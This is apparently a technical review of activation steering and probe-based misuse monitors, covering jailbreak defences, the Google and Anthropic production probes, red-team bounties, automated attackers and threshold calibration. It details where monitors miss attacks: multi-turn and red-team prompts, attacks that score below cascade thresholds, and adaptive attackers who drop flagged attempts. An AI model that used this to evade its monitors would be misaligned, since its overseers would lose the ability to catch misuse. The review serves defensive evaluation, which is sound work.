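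The test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, three models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of them, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received only the harmful question. Capping activations in several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction from 65.3–88.5% would still leave harmful answers to roughly 26–35% of the jailbreaks.

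The fitting data contained no jailbreaks but did contain role-play, the tactic these jailbreaks use. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap using the same jailbreaks and ability tests they report results on, so the results may be optimistic. Their case studies were less like the fitting data. In simulated conversations with users who had delusions or suicidal thoughts, the uncapped models drifted along the axis and encouraged the users, while the capped models suggested seeking support from other people. These are individual examples, so they don't give a success rate.

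A cap on one axis can't stop harm that doesn't involve movement along that axis. Lu and colleagues found that playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many characters, the projection onto the axis correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. A jailbreak that hides a request in a cipher without changing the model's character might not lower the projection at all.

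### Transformations tested on reworded prompts and other datasets

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested directly how maps of increasing complexity transfer to new inputs. They didn't study jailbreaks. They gave a model the same texts with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", then fitted maps from the activations under the first question to those under the second. If x is an activation written as a row and a and b are the means under the two questions, the maps are:

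| Map | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b − a | Add a fixed vector |
| Rigid | b + c(x − a)Q | Also rotate or reflect, and scale everything by c |
| Axis-scaled | b + (x − a)QD | Scale each rotated axis separately |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mix coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Apply a small neural network g |

They scored each map by how much of the difference between the two sets of activations it removed:

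R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

where X_A and X_B contain the activations under the two questions. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that does nothing scores 0. On unseen texts from the same dataset, translation accounted for the largest share of the change and the affine map added the next largest. The neural network added little more.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the effect of rewording by fitting the maps using three paraphrases of the second question and evaluating them on activations under the original wording. On Llama-3-8B, with 1,920 short stories, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted on the original question, except in the earliest layers. On LLaVA-OneVision, which also takes images as input, they did nearly as well only in deeper layers.

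Losses were larger on new datasets. Maps fitted on the emotional stories transferred worse to passages in different writing styles than maps fitted on those passages transferred to the stories. The translation, which adds a fixed vector, became much less effective in deeper layers. The affine map recovered some of that loss, but part of it remained unexplained. On LLaVA, the affine and nonlinear parts also accounted for a larger share of the change when the dataset was new. A simpler map is therefore not always safer on unfamiliar inputs, because its fixed vector can be wrong for a new dataset.

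In one experiment from the same study, the first question asked for the capital of France and the second asked how many people were in an image. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied the translation to the model's activation, the model answered "two" in their examples, whatever the image showed. With the affine map, it usually gave the right count. Refusal may need less flexibility than counting, since one refusal can suit many different harmful requests.

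### States that no prompt produces

Even when steering has the intended effect, it can put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. If the activations for the seven days of the week lay evenly around a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where no day's activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such straight paths with paths along a curved surface fitted to natural activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along the surface changed the model's answers smoothly and in order, while steering along straight paths led to outputs far from those the model normally gives.

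Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steered activations almost never match those of any prompt. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered activation and a natural one is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. The result covers difference-of-means vectors. If someone designs a vector to produce an exact match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

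The theorem doesn't measure how unusual a steered activation is. Adding a vector of length 0.000001 would normally move an activation off the isolated points too, with no noticeable effect on the model. In practice, the distance from those points matters more. Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three models, using an algorithm that can reconstruct a prompt from its natural activations. They found no match, and the prompts made from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered responses. Adding many worked examples of the desired behaviour to a prompt didn't bring its activations close to the steered ones either. These searches can't cover every prompt, but they suggest that the distance is not negligible.

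A successful steering attack doesn't prove that a prompt could cause the same harm. Steering gives the later layers activations unlike those they processed during training, so good behaviour on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour under steering. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals.

Interventions also affect probes that read the changed activations. Adding a fixed vector shifts all of a linear probe's scores at that layer by the same amount, which can cause false alarms but leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. Conditional steering shifts the scores of only the prompts that trigger it, so it can change the ranking. If a probe measures the projection onto the Assistant Axis, capping gives every activation below the cap the same score, so the score no longer reflects how far below the cap the model had drifted. A map designed to match the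 means of two groups also removes the difference a linear probe would use to separate them.

A probe on a layer before the first intervention avoids these direct effects, but it may still run on unusual text that the steered model wrote. If a probe has to use a later layer, its developers need to fit it and set its threshold with the intervention running.

### Limits compared with flexibility

The evidence favours limiting an intervention over making its map more complex than a linear one. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear map with a two-layer neural network, refusals of jailbreaks on Llama rose only from 91.9% to 93.4%. They judged the linear version better overall and suspected that the network had overfitted. Some dependence on the input is clearly useful, though, since AlphaSteer kept abilities that the fixed vector destroyed. AlphaSteer is both more flexible than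 a fixed vector and restricted on harmless prompts, so its results can't separate the effects of these two properties.

A comparison in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) gives similar evidence. The paper takes an ordinary steering method and multiplies its change at each token by a single learned number, so that some tokens get little or no steering. On all three models tested, this gave a better trade-off between steering and general ability than AlphaSteer, whose performance fell most on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers ran AlphaSteer themselves as a competitor to their own method, and another team might have tuned it better.

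None of these studies compared capping with AlphaSteer on the same jailbreaks. AlphaSteer reduced harmful answers by 84–98% and capping by nearly 60%, but AlphaSteer's fitting data included jailbreaks, and the two methods were tested on different models and attacks. A cap limits only one projection of the activation, so the rest can remain unfamiliar even when that projection is brought into a familiar range.

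Lee and colleagues reversed CAST's rule for when to steer, so that a model refused everything outside one permitted topic. The rule still worked on four categories that were not used to fit it, including gambling and malware, because it only had to recognise that a prompt was not about the permitted topic. It worked better when that topic was very different from the others. Such a rule could suit a specialised assistant that answers only health questions, but it would make a general assistant refuse many harmless requests because they were unfamiliar.

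## Long inputs, jailbreaks and red-teaming in production monitors

The monitor for a public chatbot has to score everything from one-line questions to million-token collections of code, and some users try to evade it. Google and Anthropic each published a study of probes for this use in January 2026. Google's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, while Anthropic's detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

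### Short training prompts, million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues trained Google's probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attacks and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The error rates below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and may not hold for later versions of Gemini. The researchers also tested probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B, but drew the training and test data from the same datasets.

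They then tested the probes on several other kinds of input:

- long prompts, in which a short request, harmful or harmless, appears among large amounts of public code
- multi-turn conversations, some of which become malicious only gradually
- harmful requests altered with published jailbreaks
- automated red-teaming prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests

They removed about 80% of the long attacks they first collected because those attacks shared a request with the training data. They set each probe's threshold using only short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

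The probes differ mainly in how they pool tokens. In the formulas below, xⱼ is the activation at token j of n, and yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to xⱼ. Some designs have several "heads", each with its own learned vectors qₕ and vₕ.

| Design | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Averaged linear | (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ |
| Smoothed linear | maxⱼ eⱼ, where eⱼ = ½(w·xⱼ) + ½eⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)] |
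| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ vₕ·yⱼ |
| Rolling attention | the highest attention score of any ten consecutive tokens |

The next table gives error rates in percent. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further study. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the text.

| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed |
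|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 |
| Smoothed linear | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 7.61 | 38.52 |
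| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 |

As the earlier pooling formulas predict, averaging caused missed attacks on long texts, and taking the maximum caused false alarms. The averaged linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.8% for a version with fewer heads.

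The smoothed linear probe is also sensitive to isolated tokens, because the newest token's score makes up half the running average. If ordinary tokens score −1 and one spurious token scores +5, the average jumps from −1 to 2. This probe missed the fewest red-teaming prompts in the table, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks, evidently because the harmful tokens received too little of the total attention weight. These results contradict their claim that the probe raises too many alarms on long inputs.

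The selected probe keeps both error rates low by applying attention to only ten tokens at a time. It missed 7 of 231 long attacks, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%. Kramár and colleagues chose this design partly for its test results, so those results may be slightly optimistic.

Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the training system had to keep moving them in and out.

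A better pooling rule could therefore replace long training examples, but the selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of red-teaming prompts. The miss rate on red-teaming prompts also depends on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, the same design flagged only 0.4% of harmless long prompts, but it missed 10% of long attacks and 70% of red-teaming prompts.

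They also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, the search produced a probe that also takes maxima over tokens. The final version missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. Some long prompts had guided the search, so long prompts were not an entirely new kind of input for this probe.

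### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe's score s and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, to decide which prompts need a more expensive check:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model decides
- if s ≥ τ₂, the prompt sets off an alarm

When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way, the weighted error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone. Another cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. They found these settings by trying many thresholds on the test data, and most settings have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the improvement over Flash is less certain than the cost saving.

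Kramár and colleagues report weighted errors of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. Those totals match a weight of 2 for each missed-attack rate, although the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, the published error rates give about 4.2% and 3.1%, which puts the probe further behind Flash than the reported totals do.

A cascade can't catch an attack that scores below τ₁, because it never sends that attack to the language model. Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks score below τ₁, 60 fall between the thresholds and 30 score above τ₂. If the language model misses a fifth of the 60 it receives, the cascade misses 10 + 12 = 22 attacks. With a perfect language model, it would still miss the 10 below τ₁. Lowering τ₁ would catch more attacks but send more harmless prompts to the language model.

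### Learning from labels for whole exchanges

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers evaded them by scattering a harmful request across a longer text, or by having the model answer in disguised language that looked harmless without the prompt. The newer system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, a combination Anthropic calls an exchange.

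Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made such a probe part of a production system. The probe reads the activations of every layer and scores each token, so the system can stop an answer before the model finishes writing it.

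The training labels apply to whole exchanges, however. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that had to call every token harmful would learn the wrong lesson from them. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first replace each score with the average z̄ₜ over the latest 16 tokens, which reduces the effect of isolated spikes. They then minimise a weighted loss,

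Σₜ ωₜ · loss(z̄ₜ, y), where ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and the loss at each token is the negative log of the probability the probe assigns to that label. Tokens with high scores get most of the weight.

For example, suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 2. The last point gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 if all three points counted equally, so the probe is penalized little for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.12 instead of 0.72. Training therefore penalizes a single confident false alarm heavily, which fits the harm it would do in use by blocking the rest of the answer.

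Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to extract harmful information. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

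These results are compatible with the poor performance of Google's linear probes. Kramár and colleagues trained their smoothed probe to classify averages over whole texts and added the running average only afterwards, so its training didn't penalise brief spikes. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test texts to 20,000 tokens, so they didn't test the million-token inputs on which Google's averaged probe failed.

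Labelling smaller pieces of text can help a probe locate harmful content more accurately. Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested this at Reflection AI, which makes the Beam language model, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). A language model divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. The probe reads activations from one layer and carries forward a summary of earlier tokens as it scores each new one.

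Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on chunk labels with otherwise identical probes trained on one label per conversation. They used a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. For harmful requests, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 and the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. The chunk-trained probe was slightly worse at ranking whole conversations, scoring 0.947 compared with 0.958. Whole-conversation labels may therefore be enough for an operator who reviews conversations afterwards, but not for one who wants to interrupt harmful answers while letting refusals continue.

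Even with chunk labels, the first alarm did not always come in the first harmful chunk. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, it came before that chunk in 279, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The other 168 had no alarm.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues also trained two text classifiers, each a separate language model that reads the exchange. The two text classifiers ranked attempted attacks more similarly than the probe and the better text classifier did, although all three were trained on the same data. Since the probe tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers, averaging its score with a text classifier's reduced successful attacks much more than averaging the two text classifiers' scores did.

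In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an attack −1 and the classifier gives it 3, the final score is 0.8, so the classifier can offset a somewhat low probe score. Unlike the probe in Google's cascade, this one can't flag an exchange without the second classifier. It can still clear one by itself, so an attack with a low enough probe score gets through without the classifier checking it.

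The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the classifier, so monitoring cost about a fortieth as much as having a language model read every exchange. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight using the same attacks they tested on, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result.

### Red-teamers who adapt

Recorded attacks test a detector against methods people have already tried. To look for new ones, Cunningham and colleagues offered outsiders up to $35,000 to attack the complete system. Participants could see how the system responded and change their approach. They had to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons.

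Cunningham and colleagues called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The table compares four generations of safeguards, and its last column gives the share of production queries each would refuse.

| Safeguards | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries flagged, % |
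|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe with a text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to develop, and nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail.

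Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is good evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. If vulnerabilities were found at the same rate as with the oldest safeguards, that many queries would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. One vulnerability is also close to what we would expect if the system were no better than the two intermediate ones. The queries aren't independent either. Participants made nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea.

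Over time, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking criteria, and changed the payments to favour strategies that worked on every question. The models behind the safeguards were different too. Some of these changes probably made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the comparison could understate the improvement as well as overstate it.

No contest participant fully defeated the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a contest without a complete break doesn't show that one is impossible. Cunningham and colleagues don't report an equivalent expert attack on the system with the probe. They also warn that software faults can let attacks through even when the classifiers work perfectly, a risk that tests of a probe alone would miss.

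Anthropic also uses paid attackers to test for other threats. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a live bug bounty for prompt injection, covering coding, computer use and web browsing.

### Automated attackers with and without feedback

Google's red-teaming prompts come from a weaker kind of attacker. Kramár and colleagues first built a system in which a language model made up to ten attempts at each harmful request. After each attempt, it learned whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. They compared this with simply repeating the first attempt. If M of N independent first attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

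1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

An attack that succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Across 100 requests, repeated attempts worked better than learning from feedback at every number of attempts, so Kramár and colleagues built the final test set from single attempts. The selected probe's 42% miss rate therefore comes from prompts that nobody had adapted to that probe. A skilled person might still learn from feedback even though this one attacker didn't, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

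The calculation also shows why a miss rate per attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Alfano and colleagues observed this with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. They replayed its successful attacks on Beam and counted those that their probe had not flagged by the end of the model's answer. The estimated success rate fell by 93%, from 8.27% to 0.56% of attempts, but the number of harmful tasks for which at least one attack worked fell by only 79%, from 77 to 16 out of 88.

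Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam's existing safeguards but received no feedback from the new probe. An attacker with that feedback could discard the flagged attempts and build on the others. The threshold also allowed a fairly high rate of false positives, since Alfano and colleagues set it to flag up to 5% of harmless validation conversations, many of them about security. On isolated requests about cyberattacks, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones at the same threshold.

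### What live traffic can and can't measure

Tests on live traffic avoid the problem that test prompts may not resemble real ones. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in the background on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, recording which queries it would have refused but not refusing any. It flagged 0.05% of them. Anthropic had earlier published a rate of 0.38% for its first system, but a fairer comparison is the 0.073% flagged by the newer study's own version of that system. The two intermediate systems flagged slightly fewer queries than the system with the probe.

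The flag rate combines two quantities that the operator would like to know separately. If a share π of queries are attacks,

share flagged = π × share of attacks caught + (1 − π) × false positive rate

A monitor that flags 0.05% of a million queries raises 500 alarms. If 100 of those queries were attacks, a monitor that caught all of them would raise 400 false alarms, and one that caught none would raise 500. Both would have the same overall flag rate, so when attacks are this rare, the flag rate on live traffic gives a tight upper limit on false alarms but almost no information about missed attacks.

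Reviewing the flagged queries would show how many were real attacks, but finding missed attacks is harder. If one unflagged query in a million is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one. In a cascade, reviewers can start with queries that the probe scored as suspicious but the classifier then cleared. This won't find attacks that the probe scored as harmless, which are the most likely to involve inputs unlike its training data.

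The correct label can be unclear even to reviewers who read the conversation. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations, but 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm. They read some of this second group, and many appeared to be harmful. They also excluded chunks that their labelling system couldn't classify definitively, so their error rates don't cover the most ambiguous cases.

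The probe performed worse on deployment data than on Reflection AI's synthetic data. At one fixed threshold, it caught 97.8% of harmful conversations and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones in the synthetic data, compared with 92.5% and 6.9% in the deployment data. At a stricter threshold, detection fell to 92.1% on the synthetic data and 72.7% on the deployment data. The training set included conversations from both sources, so the probe could do even worse on an entirely new source.

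Ordinary programming was easier for the probe. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some with more than a million tokens, and it flagged 0.56% at the more permissive threshold. Most of its training conversations were long, with a median of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000, so it had to extrapolate less than Google's probe, which was trained only on short prompts. The low rate on coding sessions is weak evidence of how often it would flag security professionals, whose legitimate work looks much more like an attack.

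Recorded attacks, paid attackers and live traffic therefore test probes in different ways. A recorded set lets researchers compare several probes on the same inputs, but its attacks become familiar and developers may tune their probes to them. Paid attackers can adapt and find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, but their success depends on their skill, time and access. Live traffic contains the real mix of users, including their ordinary requests, but few confirmed attacks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides ways of measuring model behavior into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

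### What the companies disclose

Several companies besides Google now describe probes as part of working systems. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire published accounts of their activation monitors in autumn 2026, and Goodfire's covers production monitors for the Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's probe combines a small neural network with attention that gives older tokens less weight, and is trained on one label per conversation turn.

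OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system for monitoring its own models, with activation probes at the lowest level. The levels above are a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, further automated investigation, and people who respond. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The system targets unauthorised behaviour by AI agents rather than users' requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results for misuse probes don't carry over to it.

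Other statements give less detail about the detectors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking safeguards and monitoring for publicly available models. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5. That statement doesn't show whether those protections still include the 2026 probe or whether Anthropic has retrained it for the newer models' activations.

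The two January studies omit facts that outsiders need to judge the deployed monitors. Kramár and colleagues don't identify the design or threshold that Google uses in Gemini, or report how often the monitor raises an alarm on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate but not how many flagged queries were real attacks, or how the rate varies with language, topic or length. The rate was 0.05% overall but could be much higher among chemists or biologists, who make up a small share of users. Neither team published the private prompts it used to test its probes, so other researchers can't repeat the main experiments.

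Some of this secrecy is justified, because exact thresholds and examples of missed attacks would help people evade the monitors. Summary figures, such as the share of alarms that reviewers confirmed, would help attackers much less. Outside experts can also examine confidential details without publishing them. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of this kind with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring systems among the things they will evaluate, and sets out rules for resolving disputes and publishing findings.

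## Audits of alarm thresholds on new inputs

An alarm threshold can be wrong for new inputs even if the probe ranks them as accurately as before. A change of topic or a model update can add about the same amount to every score, which leaves the AUROC intact but changes the error rates at that threshold.

For example, suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful prompts, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false positive rate. The table shows how this monitor performs under four conditions.

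| Change on new inputs | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | Caught after resetting the threshold to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 26% | 99% | 91% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.4% | 64% | 91% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 2 | 0.760 | 5% | 26% | 26% |

If new inputs shift every score by the same amount, a new threshold fully fixes the problem. But it can't help when harmful inputs score in the same range as harmless ones, and this failure would be very hard to see in the flag rate on live traffic.

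### Thresholds moved from one kind of text to another

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a nearly pure shift in scores. They built probes to detect violations of written rules in 20 areas, including data protection and finance, then tested each area's probe and threshold on every other area. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.952 within an area to 0.943 across areas. But thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in new areas, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of cases. Deleting the rule from the text didn't reduce the probes' accuracy, so they may detect a general sign of wrongdoing, which would explain why the ranking transferred well.

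Scores can also shift downwards. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of a probe's scores on general training text were above its threshold. The share fell to 3.8% on answers full of numbers and rose to 12.7% on chat instructions.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect on jailbreak detectors. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless instructions from Dolly, then applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts written by real chatbot users. The table gives percentages for their linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve jailbreak families.

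| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 3–5%, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. Its high detection rates with the Dolly threshold had depended on flagging too many ordinary users. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on ToxicChat, the probe caught only 19–42% of attacks.

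The probe's training data included other Dolly prompts, which may have made the Dolly threshold especially low. Developers who set a threshold on the same kind of harmless text they used to train the probe could also set it too low.

### Four tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao tested whether activation monitors meet a false-alarm target when their thresholds are final before the test begins. The four tests covered different predictions:

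- whether a request is high-stakes, using data from McKenzie and colleagues
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it starts to answer
- whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output, using AgentDojo
- whether a browser agent will fail a task in a customer-management program, using ST-WebAgentBench

In each test, Gao set thresholds for 5% and 10% false alarms on separate harmless examples. The method requires 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the target, assuming that new harmless inputs come from the same distribution. The table gives error and detection rates, in percent, for probes that use only activations.

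| Test | AUROC | False positives, 5% target | Caught, 5% target | False positives, 10% target | Caught, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
| Injected instructions, last token | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| Injected instructions, average of tokens | 0.922 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Browser tasks | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

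No monitor met Gao's requirement of catching at least 80% of positive cases at both thresholds. Adding activations to a text-only monitor still raised the share of high-stakes requests caught at the 5% target from 38% to 64%. Activations also improved the detection of refusals, but they gave no clear improvement over text in the two agent tests.

The AgentDojo probe caught none of the 38 unsafe cases despite its AUROC of 0.922, but the two figures measure different things. The agent attempted each case ten times, and some cases included both safe and unsafe attempts. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts cases in which the monitor flagged at least one unsafe attempt. A flag on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the whole case, so the threshold has to exceed the highest safe score in most cases.

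The number of attempts affects the result. When Gao reanalysed the data using only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% target, compared with 5% with all ten attempts. The reanalysis included only 14 unsafe cases.

Three monitors exceeded the 10% target for false alarms. The last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and the text monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 20%. The probe that averages over tokens raised none, but it also missed every unsafe case.

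### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Gao identifies three obstacles to a working alarm: too few harmless examples to set a threshold, too many harmless inputs that score as high as harmful ones, and calibration data that differs from the data in use.

The minimum number of examples follows from a short calculation. With m harmless examples, the strictest threshold the data can supply is their highest score. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless inputs exceed. The threshold is too low if it falls below t, which happens only if all m examples score below t. If the examples are independent, the probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at δ or less, we need

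(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so an operator needs 59 examples. With δ unchanged, a target of 10% requires 29 examples, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995.

The browser test had only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration. Even for a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores has a 0.9²³ = 8.9% chance of being too low, so Gao set no threshold. Taking more scores from the same task doesn't solve this problem, because they aren't independent. The test data contained 2,237 scored actions but only 28 harmless task templates.

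Having only the minimum number of harmless examples, 59, makes the threshold stricter than necessary. The operator has to use the highest score, which on average only one harmless input in 60, or 1.7%, exceeds. With 93 examples, the operator can use the second-highest score and still have 95% confidence of meeting a 5% false positive target. The high-stakes test had 69 examples, so its threshold was the highest score. This helps explain why the false positive rate was only 1% and the probe missed half of the high-stakes requests.

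### Overlapping scores and unlike calibration data

More calibration examples don't help much if harmful and harmless scores overlap near the threshold. The refusal test had 372 harmless examples, but even a 5% threshold without the extra margin for 95% confidence caught only 74.8% of refusals.

After seeing the test results, Gao trained the refusal probe to rank well only where the false positive rate is at most 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% target reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

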